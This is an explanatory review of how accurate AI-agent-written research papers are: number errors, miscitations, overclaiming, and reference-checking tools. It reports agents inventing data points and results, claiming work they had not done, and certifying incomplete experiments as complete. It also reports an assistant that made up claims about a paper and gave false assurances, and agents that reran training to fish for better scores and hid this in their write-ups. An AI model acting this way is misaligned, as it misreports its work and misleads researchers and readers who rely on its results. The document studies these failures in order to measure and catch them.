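The auditing models came from the same family as the writing models, so they could have missed the same errors. To test this, a team member recomputed 122 of the numbers by hand without seeing the models' verdicts. A second person repeated 50 of them and agreed with the first on 47. The hand check found 16 errors: 10 of the 13 numbers that both models had flagged, 4 of the 9 they disagreed on, and 2 that both had passed. That is 5.3% of the 300 numbers, so people and models roughly agree on the error rate but not on which numbers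 are wrong.

The average revised draft had about 30 new or changed numbers, so a 4.3% error rate means about 1.3 wrong numbers per draft. The main effect of working for a reviewer was that the agents wrote more numbers, which increased N in the formula for surviving errors. Haiku added or changed 808 numbers with review and 106 without it. Nguyen and Bagci confirmed 16 errors with review and seven without, but they didn't audit every number, so the true counts may be higher. Across all the drafts, the revising agent had repeated about half of the confirmed errors from the starting draft.

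### Papers that agents research and write alone

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both doing the research and writing the paper, which is harder than revising a draft from existing results. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each problem was an unpublished follow-up to an existing paper. The agents received that paper with its code and data, a description of the follow-up and the conditions it had to meet. They could use the internet and had no time limit, and each could restart several times to improve its work. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems and produced 135 papers with code and logs.

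A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then judged each paper four times against three sets of conditions, for integrity, completeness and scientific quality. The integrity conditions require, for instance, that the numbers in the paper trace back to the logs and that the code does what the paper describes. Only 21 of the 135 papers met every integrity condition. GPT-6 Astra itself wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four and the other six agents wrote none. No paper met all three sets of conditions.

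Of the 114 failed papers, 90 did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented values typed into the code as if the program had computed them. Many of the papers had several faults.

A paper failed if it missed any of its integrity conditions, and the average paper faced about 18, so the 84% failure rate doesn't mean that most of what these papers contain is false. An agent that met each of 18 conditions 90% of the time, independently, would meet all of them in only 15% of its papers. Claude Opus 5.5 met about 90% of its conditions, and 27% of its papers passed. Its pass rate was higher than 15% because its failures clustered in particular papers. If the pass mark is lowered to 90% of the conditions, 31 papers pass, and they still come from the same three agents.

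Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see how the faults survived. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its script for launching the experiments left out one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, using the list from the same faulty script. The program reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent trusted that result in its later reviews.

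### Real values in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed the judgments and files that Lee and colleagues had released, to find out why papers failed. The failures were mostly on checks that compare the text with the work. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 52% of the relevant checks, and numbers that it couldn't trace properly in 38%. Checks for hard-coded values failed only 1% of the time. The wrong claims were typically close to the truth. For example, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repeat runs where there had been nine.

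They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Annotators saw each number in its context, together with the closest matches in the agent's result files, and could search the other files. They gave these labels:

| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A saved result gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value appears only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
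| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it wrongly | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared somewhere in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share at 81% after correcting for their sample, which included extra numbers that their automatic claim-to-evidence checker had accepted.

Some of the 47 are clear cases of misattribution. One paper reported a fidelity (how closely a quantum calculation matches its target) of 0.9992 for its new method, but in the files that value belongs to the baseline method. Another reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed model, but that number was a standard deviation from a different experiment. A third presented the result of a single run as the average of three.

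Two annotators separately labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94% of them, after the main annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers from scratch, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards "wrong source". The count of 47 could therefore be too low.

Some of the 47 may not really be misattributed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also took 1,351 numbers from the papers, made them wrong by adding seven to the last decimal place (0.4583 became 0.4590), and searched the files for the altered values. About 88% matched a value in the files. An agent's files contain so many values that a made-up number would often match one by chance, and an annotator would then label it "wrong source". The observed share of 89% is close to what chance alone could produce.

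The test may exaggerate the problem, because the altered values are close to real results and a wholly invented number might match less often. In the clear cases, the match is for a closely related quantity, so coincidence is unlikely. But the 47 include weaker cases. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. An agent seems to have had little reason to copy that number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report how many of the 47 are of each type. Their labels show that very few unsupported numbers can be proved to be inventions, but not that four in five are real results in the wrong place.

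A number marked "not found" wasn't necessarily invented either. Some of the six numbers in that group were quoted from earlier literature, so they would not appear in an agent's result files. Others looked like results of calculations that the agent had done while writing and never saved. A few had no candidate source, but even those could have come from a file that the agent overwrote. To prove invention, an investigator generally needs a record of the agent producing the number, such as its script or action log.

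### A case of invention

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of a language model and agent software on 100 tasks based on published science, and had an AI judge inspect all 800 runs. In one run, an agent built on the model MiniMax-M3 was doing a meta-analysis of trials that measured weight gain at different doses, and needed the average and spread for each group in each trial. For one source, the tool that fetched the page returned a message saying that these figures were in tables stored as images, which it couldn't read. The message also said, "I cannot fabricate or estimate these numbers."

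The agent then supplied the missing averages itself. In comments in its script, it described how it would "reconstruct" them from fragments of text and an assumed weight gain of about 2,800 grams in the control group. It combined these figures with others and reported the pooled effects as findings. At the 15% dose, it reported a pooled effect of −2.55 (p = 0.047), meaning that treated animals gained about two and a half standard deviations less weight than the control group.

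Fei and colleagues treat this as a borderline case. Some of the trial data were genuine, and the agent labelled the step a reconstruction in its code. But the conclusion about dose still depended on values nobody had measured, and the p-value gave it a precision the data couldn't support. The agent may have calculated the statistics correctly. Recomputing the pooled effect from its input table would give the same answer, because the table already contained the invented values.

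Other cases fall between a careless error and a fabrication. In a different run, an agent using GPT-5 mini reported that removing half of a small neural network's connections cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The agent's data file gives 1,191.4 picojoules both with and without those connections. The agent had halved the figure in the text because it assumed that half the connections would use half the energy. That assumption could be reasonable for some hardware, but the agent presented an estimate as an experimental result.

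Models also sometimes describe calculations that never took place. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), two experts confirmed ten responses in which a model falsely claimed to have run a program and obtained a result. The study searched only for certain wordings, so the count doesn't measure how often this happens.

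Invented results are much more common with some models than with others. The AI judge in Fei and colleagues' study found them in three of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. These counts are approximate because the judge makes mistakes. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, about 85% of the faults it reported were ones the experts had marked, but that figure covers all 45 types of fault in the study, and the judge's accuracy on invented results could be different. Claims that merely lacked support appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight systems. Fei and colleagues conclude that stronger models are unlikely to remove such claims, because the evidence needed to catch them is already in the agent's folder and nothing makes the agent compare it with the text.

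Other studies use "fabrication" more broadly. *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to check the results in AI-generated papers against their code, and counted a result as fabricated if it differed at all from what running the code produced. A rounding slip or a value from the wrong run could qualify. According to *VeriLoop* (2026), 85.9% of the fabricated results that FabScore identified contradicted results already recorded in logs. Each of these could be a copying error, a misattributed number or an invention.

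### Why the rates differ so much

At the low end, the hand audit in *ScientistCrew* (2026) found one wrong number among 618 in five finished papers. The main results for papers written by agents look like this:

| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *ScientistCrew* | Wrong numbers in finished papers | 0.2% of numbers |
| Nguyen and Bagci | Numbers added or changed in revision that the raw data contradict | 4% of numbers, up to 7% with disputed ones |
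| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Numbers that match something in the files, but not the right result | 23–31% of numbers, after weighting |
| Fei and colleagues | Runs with invented results | 3–36% of runs, depending on the model |
| Lee and colleagues | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence | 63% of papers |

The rates vary partly because of the unit of counting. The papers in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process contain an average of about 147 decimal values or percentages. If only 1% of 147 numbers were wrong, and the errors were independent, 77% of papers would contain at least one error. A rate of 63% of papers is therefore compatible with a low error rate per number. However, the judge examined only a few numbers in each paper, so it probably missed many errors.

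Much of the gap between Nguyen and Bagci's 4% and Alfaqeeh and colleagues' 23–31% comes from how they defined an error. Nguyen and Bagci's auditors recalculated each value from the raw data. If an agent worked out a new average correctly while writing, they counted it as correct, even if the agent had not saved it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for a saved result. They would count the same average as unsupported if it was missing from the files, or as having the wrong source if it happened to match something else, so their figure includes some correct numbers.

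The tasks were also very different. Nguyen and Bagci gave their agents finished experiments with readable result files, which had to contain at least a quarter of the original paper's numbers. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had to design and run the experiments first, so they had many more opportunities to lose track of what they had done. In the meta-analysis, the agent couldn't read the data it needed. An agent without good files has more reason to invent a number, because it would otherwise have to leave a gap.

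The model may matter even more than the task. On the same 15 problems, the judge found contradictory numbers in none of GPT-6 Astra's papers, three of GPT-5.6 Sol's and five of Claude Opus 5.5's, but in 11 to 14 of the papers from each of the other six agents. Longer runs had lower integrity scores, but this association disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for the agent and problem in each run. The slower agents had lower scores in general, so the association is not evidence that agents lose track as the work goes on.

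How often an agent's papers contain mismatched numbers can also depend on the kind of experiment. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research? (2026)* compared three coding agents and found mismatches in 18% of Claude Code's papers, 21% of Codex's and 33% of Kimi Code's. Codex had more mismatches than Claude Code on tasks that ran on ordinary processors but fewer on tasks that needed graphics processors, so a different mix of tasks could reverse the order of those two.

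The results also depend on which model grades the papers. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers in *Into the Unknown* and also wrote more of the passing ones than any other model, so it might have favoured its own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, and the two gave the same verdict on 22. Both found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so favouritism is unlikely to explain those agents' lead. Claude's grading was especially lenient for papers by Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The ranking of companies is therefore more reliable than the pass rate of 21 in 135.

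Comparisons with the human baseline are harder still. Nuijten and colleagues' error rate of 9.7% for p-values in psychology is higher than 4%, but statcheck would miss a correctly calculated p-value from the wrong experiment. A fair comparison would require auditing papers by people against their raw data, as Nguyen and Bagci did for the agents.

### Researchers working with an assistant

All these rates describe agents working with little or no human help. Most researchers use a model for parts of a paper and read the result before submitting it. There appears to be no published count of wrong numbers in finished papers known to have been written this way.

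The closest evidence comes from systematic reviews, where researchers ask a model to copy results from published studies into a table. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues tested ChatGPT and the research assistant Elicit against data that two people had extracted (*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*). Both tools scored roughly 89–92% on measures of how much they found and how much of it was right. Seven entries, or 4% of the extracted data, were made up. Nguyen and Bagci's figure is also 4%, but it covers every kind of wrong value.

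The error rate depends on what the model has to extract. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a test on studies in health economics and outcomes research, found that 13.4% of entries were incorrect on average, compared with 8.9% for patient characteristics and 25.4% for costs. Cost data may be harder because one study can report several totals for different periods, currencies or groups of patients, which gives a model more chances to pick the wrong one.

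In orthopaedic research, *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini Pro 3. Most of their errors were incomplete entries, such as an average without its range, and invented entries were much less common. The models sometimes assigned a surgical technique to the wrong operation, for example to a patient's first surgery when it belonged to a later repair. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe the same kind of misattribution in papers written by agents, but here the models were reading someone else's study.

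These error rates are for the tool's output before anyone corrects it. How many errors reach the finished review depends on how carefully the researcher checks the table. Helms Andersen and colleagues recommend replacing the second of two human extractors with the tool, and having a person compare the two sets of data and settle the differences. This should catch most errors that only the human or only the tool makes, but not a misreading that both share.

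*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Fable 5, while helping to write a paper, presented accurate tables from the result files alongside three unsupported claims about the paper. The author noticed inconsistencies in the model's account of how the experiment was designed, disregarded its assurances and checked the source documents. The model then admitted that it had made up the claims. Checking the tables alone would not have exposed the problem.

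## Claims that go beyond the source or the study

Miscitations and overclaims often contain the same error, a claim broader than the source or study supports. For example, a paper may present a result for two doses of a drug as a result for the drug at any dose, or a test of one program as a test of every program like it.

Miscitation was common long before language models. Two reviews of older studies estimate that 14.5% and 25.4% of citations, respectively, misquote their source. There is much less evidence on models. A hand audit of five agent-written papers found one faulty citation in 82 citing sentences, and five overclaims in 178 sentences that made claims. Most models did considerably worse in a 2025 test of research summaries, but the models in that test are now old.

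### How often people misquote their sources

Researchers measure miscitation by checking citing sentences in published papers against the works they cite. Many of these studies come from medicine, where miscitation is usually called "quotation error". Jergas and Baethge reviewed them in 2015 and found a total error rate of 25.4% and a major error rate of 11.9%, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *How Are Citations Wrong?* Mogull reviewed 15 studies in 2017 and put the total rate at 14.5% (95% confidence interval 10.5–18.6%), according to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a tool for checking manuscripts. Most of the errors Mogull counted were major, meaning that the source fails to support the statement, contradicts it or deals with something else. The two reviews' rates are therefore fairly close for major errors and differ mainly for minor ones.

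Error rates in individual studies vary far more, from 6.7% in psychiatry to over 80% in two other medical fields. *BIBAGENT* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 biomedical sample in which 39% of citations were inaccurate. Much of this variation probably comes from how strict the checkers were. A checker who counts every missing qualifier will find many more errors than one who counts only contradictions.

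The lower of the two review estimates is 14.5%. At that rate, the average paper in 2019, which had 45 references, would contain about six or seven miscitations if it cited each work once. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were fabricated in August 2025. On these figures, miscitations by people are about 50 times as common as fabricated citations.

In one of the published examples that Liu and colleagues collected, researchers wrote that they had held three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies". One of the studies they cited had only described how many focus groups other researchers held, which ranged from 1 to 96 per study across 220 papers, and recommended no number. Its authors later examined 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7% had turned a description into a recommendation.

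Some miscitations come from technical faults rather than overstated claims. A fault in the system that looks up articles by their identifiers led thousands of unrelated studies to cite a paper about how male moths choose mates. One cited it as a source for a sentence on organic materials in electronics. As with the references in the PNAS commentary, the error arose in a step that required no judgement.

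### Why miscitations are harder to count

Finding a miscitation requires reading the cited work, which is often impossible without a subscription. To test how much access matters, Li and colleagues had a language model write 6,350 miscitations of 254 papers, which a second model and human experts then checked. With the full text of the cited paper, GPT-5 detected and correctly explained 92.1% of them in at least one of three attempts. With only web search, it did so for 36.2%, although that test used only the simpler cases.

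Careful readers also disagree about how to classify these errors. Li and colleagues' categories include applying a correct finding to a population or setting that the study didn't cover, and presenting a correlation as a cause. A single word can determine whether a sentence does either. Liu and colleagues had two researchers separately classify 49 altered citations by type of error. Their agreement was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Eight language models were particularly poor at identifying over-generalisation, with scores from 0.28 to 0.53, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

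The high baseline also makes an increase in miscitations much harder to detect than an increase in fabricated citations, which Zhao and colleagues could measure against a small and fairly stable share of unmatched references. If language models raised the miscitation rate from 14.5% to 15%, the increase would be almost twice the whole fabricated share in PubMed Central. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would have to check about 79,000 citing sentences from before the change and as many from after it. A rise to 20% would require only about 740 from each period. The 2024 biomedical sample contained 3,063 citations, so repeating it today could reveal an increase of three or four percentage points but not one of half a point.

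Li and colleagues' collection and Liu and colleagues' collection are both useful for testing a checker, but they can't be used to estimate how often models miscite, because nearly all the errors in them are deliberate distortions of correct statements.

### Citations in papers that agents wrote

The most direct evidence on model-written text comes from a small audit in *ScientistCrew* by Nguyen and Bagci (2026), who also wrote *PaperAnchor*. Their system, also called ScientistCrew, uses 30 agents to turn a folder of research results into a paper and checks the output of each step. Two raters examined five finished papers without knowing which system had written each one. ScientistCrew had written two, and a single agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had written three.

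A check of 82 sentences that cite other work found one problem, a citation that only partly supports its sentence. At Mogull's rate of 14.5%, about 12 of the sentences would have had problems. ScientistCrew's built-in citation checker doesn't explain the low count, because the single agent, which had no such checker, wrote 57 of the 82 sentences.

This doesn't establish that agents cite more accurately than people. With one error in 82, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%, and five papers from three tasks can't represent research in general. The raters may also have been less strict than those in the medical studies. They received the paper, the study's results and sheets to fill in, but apparently no copies of the cited works, so they could have missed statements that agree with a work's abstract but misreport details in its full text.

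An earlier version of ScientistCrew did worse. All nine references in its paper were real, but the newer version's citation auditor found two miscitations. One sentence said that MentorNet, a method for training on data with wrong labels, chooses the samples on which the model's error is small. MentorNet instead learns how much weight to give each sample. Both approaches deal with wrong labels, so a reader who knows the field only slightly would accept the sentence. The paper also credited a survey with a way of grouping methods that the survey doesn't use.

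### Summaries that widen the findings

A model that summarises a study for an author may widen its conclusion before any citation exists. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals. They coded a text as generalised if its results contained at least one of these:

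- a generic statement, which applies a finding to a whole category without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective")
- a finding in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people or things studied
- a recommendation to act

A language model's summary can make a broader claim than its source. For example, a trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 turned this into a general statement that the drug is effective and safe for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and added the claim that the drug is safe.

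Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. These are the corresponding counts for the models' summaries, with a plain request and with a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
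| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of an elephant after being told not to. A simpler explanation is that the prompt may have produced longer summaries, which have more chances to include a broad sentence, and one such sentence is enough for a summary to count as generalised. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

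The study's headline ratios are easy to misread. The figure of 39 for LLaMA 3.3 is a ratio of odds, although Peters and Chin-Yee describe the model's summaries as 39 times more likely than the originals to generalise. The summaries generalised in 89 of 100 cases and the originals in 20 of 100, so the summaries did so about 4.5 times as often. The odds were 89 to 11 (8.1) for the summaries and 20 to 80 (0.25) for the originals, which gives a ratio of about 32 before statistical adjustment.

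Their praise for Claude also needs a qualification. They recommend Claude for this work and report that its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was 40, double that of the originals. ChatGPT-4.5's count was 41, which was significantly worse than the originals, so a difference of one summary in a hundred put the two models on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

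Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader statements were true, and their definition includes some fairly harmless changes. For example, it counts a summary saying that coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract said it "did not". Many scientists would use the present tense there too. The most consequential type of change, turning a finding into a recommendation, was rare. When given the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo did this in five of 200 summaries, compared with 51 changes to a generic statement and 41 to the present tense.

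Peters and Chin-Yee tested the six newer models in March 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Those six generally did worse than the four older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect this is because training on human ratings rewards confident answers. But ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, so the rates don't simply rise with each release, and we can't extend them to the models of late 2026.

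### Five sentences that claimed too much

The ScientistCrew audit tested newer models on the harder task of writing a whole paper. The raters checked 618 numbers and found one wrong, a p-value that doesn't match the results. They also read 179 sentences that make claims and disagreed about whether one was too broad. Of the other 178, they judged five (2.8%) too broad. Four of the five papers had at least one overclaim, and none had more than two.

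Three sentences from the papers show how ordinary these errors look. Each system wrote a paper about label noise, meaning wrong labels in the data a program learns from. The study had trained only a logistic regression, with and without a filter for suspicious labels, and a small neural network. ScientistCrew's abstract began, "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers." The single agent wrote, "Label noise hurts simple classifiers." Another paper included the claim that a measure of accuracy "does not improve", which was true on average but not in one of the settings in the paper's own table.

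A linear classifier separates two groups by adding up weighted features and comparing the total with a threshold. Logistic regression is one way to choose the weights. Support vector machines and perceptrons choose them by other rules, so wrong labels could affect them differently. The study tested only logistic regression, on two small datasets. The sentence about linear classifiers may well be true, but a reader would wrongly think the study had compared several of them.

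ScientistCrew has a claim auditor, an agent meant to catch sentences that claim more than the data support, but it approved one because of how the system stores evidence. Before any writing starts, an agent compiles a ledger of claims that the data support, each with its scope and strength. The ledger contained a correct claim about logistic regression, which is one kind of linear classifier. The paper said more broadly that wrong labels can reduce the accuracy of "a linear classifier". The auditor linked this sentence to the ledger claim, saw that the data supported that claim, and approved the sentence without checking whether it went beyond the evidence. When the same auditor read the finished paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence.

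Nguyen and Bagci then changed the ledger so that it also lists what the study did not test. An entry might give the term "linear classifiers" and note that the study tested only logistic regression. A program rejects any sentence that uses a listed term, unless the sentence cites other work, presents the term as a limitation or names what the study actually tested. The auditor must also give a separate verdict on each sentence with a word such as "all" or "every". On the five papers, the old and new checks performed as follows:

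| Check | Overclaims caught, of 5 | Acceptable sentences flagged, of 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim auditor | 3 | 24 |
| Auditor with the list of limits | 4 | 21 |
| Program that searches for listed terms | 2 | 12 |

The improved auditor caught four overclaims instead of three, and the additional one was the sentence about "simple classifiers". Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing the raters' labels, so the rules had an advantage on these five papers that they won't have on new ones. Nguyen and Bagci also built the tool, although they report its failures openly and say the result shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Most flags are still false alarms, and someone using the improved auditor would have to read 25 flagged sentences to find the four overclaims.

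The comparison also didn't test the change during writing, where it matters most because that is when the auditor relied on the ledger and the failure occurred. Both auditors read finished papers, and under those conditions even the original one caught the "linear classifiers" sentence. To show that the new ledger prevents the failure, ScientistCrew would have to write new papers with the limits in place, and people would have to audit them.

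A second experiment shows that tests with planted errors can overstate how well auditors detect errors. Nguyen and Bagci altered one finished paper, redirecting five citations to the wrong works and widening six claims. The auditors caught all 11 errors in each of three attempts. They raised no false alarms on the untouched citations and only two in 57 judgments of untouched claims. But the same claim auditor caught three of five overclaims that agents had produced naturally.

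The planted claims were mostly contradictions. In one, a difference that was not significant at 20% noise was called significant "at every noise rate". Another was that the method beats existing ones, although the study had not compared them. An auditor can catch these by comparing the claim with the relevant result or noticing that there is none. The term "linear classifiers" does not contradict the data, so to catch it an auditor must know that it covers more than the study tested.

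### Reporting only the best run

A claim can also go too far because of what the paper leaves out. Suppose a paper says that a new training method gained 1.5 points. The number is correct, but it comes from the best of ten nearly identical runs, and the paper doesn't mention the others. Readers will expect the method to gain them about 1.5 points, which is more than the evidence supports.

If a method has no effect and its scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the average gain is zero for a single run but about 1.5 points for the best of ten. More runs also increase the risk of a falsely significant result. If each run has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

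Owen and Bye (2026) summarise InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a method for improving a trained language model and beat a strong existing method. Their results were compared with those of a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Both agents struggled and began to repeat almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model during training.

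Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Without the extra runs, Fable 5's method had no benefit. Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain in the human-written paper on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the slower training. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so checking each sentence against the results might find nothing wrong. People discovered the omission because they could read the agents' transcripts.

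Repeating a run and keeping the best result is legitimate when the aim is to get a good product. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, distinguishes this from using repeated runs to compare methods. A few attempts were enough to select a good piece of work, as long as someone first checked that it followed the rules. Ranking the agents and models reliably took tens of runs. The study also tested the selected work on data from a later year, which showed how much the original scores had overstated each gain. An author can honestly publish the best of ten models, but the evidence for the method is the average of all ten.

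Papers written by people have a similar weakness. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined published methods for improving agents by changing their prompts, memory or tools. The differences between the methods were about as large as the variation between runs of the same method, so a ranking from single runs depends mostly on luck. The largest reported gains came from shortcuts in the tests and vanished once they were fixed. This doesn't imply that the researchers hid any runs. Even if a paper reports every run, "our method is better" is too strong a claim when the difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

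### Do models overclaim more than people?

The best evidence on summaries is that the models of 2024 and early 2025 overgeneralised more than human experts. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with the experts who write short summaries of medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles, while the models' odds of generalising were 4.85 times those of the experts. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a generalised conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would. The comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but not Claude, the model family that stayed closest to the originals. The experts were also a high standard for comparison, since specialists writing for other specialists have less reason to exaggerate than a university press office.

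Scientists often generalise in their own papers. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 contained at least one generalised conclusion, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals and 20 from medical journals. Some of these conclusions are surely justified, but they are so common that it is hard to treat broad wording as a sign that a model wrote the text. Models could also have learned the habit from such papers.

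In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, 68 of 135 papers claimed work that never took place, which is the strongest evidence against agents that write whole papers. Human authors sometimes do this too, but a rate near 50% would be extraordinary. However, weaker agents wrote most of the failing papers, and all the agents had to design and run difficult experiments first. The agents in the ScientistCrew audit started from finished results and overclaimed in only 2.8% of their claim sentences. Both audited systems ran on Claude models, so other models might do worse.

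A cautiously worded paper can still overclaim. A sentence with "may" or "suggests" in it can describe the wrong population or rest on a selected run. The trade publication R&D World reports on an experiment in which two agents each took the research question of an unpublished conference paper, and the paper's original authors then reviewed the agents' work. The prose was "heavily hedged", but the reviewers criticised unsupported conclusions and rejected both papers. One reviewer thought the results came from choices made after seeing the data.

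Agents can also report a weak result plainly. ScientistCrew wrote a paper about a method for outlining objects in images, and stated in the abstract and headings that the method's small advantage disappeared after a correction for multiple comparisons. The system's own LLM reviewers gave the paper 3.25 out of 10, compared with 5 for another ScientistCrew paper with a clearer finding, and complained that the abstract focused on the testing procedure. A weak result deserves a somewhat lower score, but an agent that revises its text to raise such scores would have a reason to leave out the procedure.

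The answer for summaries therefore doesn't carry over to papers, where we still don't know how models compare with people. One task in the ScientistCrew audit could have tested this directly. An agent rewrote a paper from the 2025 CVPR computer-vision conference using only the paper's experiment notes, and the raters found no overclaim that they agreed on. However, they didn't audit the published original.

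## Automatic checks on references, numbers and claims

Authors, reviewers and editors rarely have time to check every reference and number in a paper, so researchers have written programs to check them. Programs that look for fabricated citations catch most of them, but also flag so many real references that a person has to check each flag. Programs that look for miscitations are less accurate and often can't obtain the cited work. The most effective check on numbers so far requires the writing agent to supply a short program that recomputes each one. In its developers' main test, this check removed every planted error when it ran automatically, but hardly any when the agent could choose whether to use it.

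### Looking up a reference

A reference checker takes a paper or a reference list and gives a verdict on each reference. Most follow roughly the same steps:

1. The program splits each reference into its title, authors, year, journal and any identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article.
2. It follows the identifier or searches for the title in several databases. For example, the tool in *CheckIfExist* (2026) uses Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.
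3. It compares the title, and in some tools the authors and year, with the closest record.
4. It accepts clear matches and leaves the rest for a person to check.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, gives exact rules for the third step. The program scores the similarity of two titles by counting single-character changes, as Sakai and colleagues did. A score of at least 85% is a match, 50–85% is a partial match and anything lower is no match. "A survey of large language models for medicine" and the same title ending in "finance" would score about 87%, so the program also requires every long word to have a close counterpart in the other title. It reports "not found" only if every database responded. If a search failed, it reports "not checked", because a failed search isn't evidence that the work doesn't exist.

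The last step can take a lot of work. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, 239 references to the field's own journals and conferences had no title match. The auditors removed those with a credible publication record, and a second reviewer searched databases, publishers' pages and the web for the rest. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches failed and some of its details were verifiably false.

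### How the tools perform

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong authors, faulty DOIs and works they couldn't verify.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
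| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged about three quarters of each group, so its flags didn't help tell problem references from sound ones in this test. It is designed for papers in the ACL conference format, which may explain the poor result. The test can't reliably rank the tools because it is small and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document.

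A newer tool, CiteTracer (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026, *Source or It Didn't Happen*), wrongly flags far fewer real references. It searches its own record of verified references first, then any links in the reference, then eight academic databases and finally the web, stopping as soon as one source confirms the reference. It marks cases it can't settle as "potential", such as an author cited as Kate whom the databases list as Katherine. On references in BibTeX, a format with a labelled field for each detail, it called 34 of 1,023 real references hallucinated (3.3%). When it read the references from a PDF, it did the same for 69 of 1,015 (6.8%).

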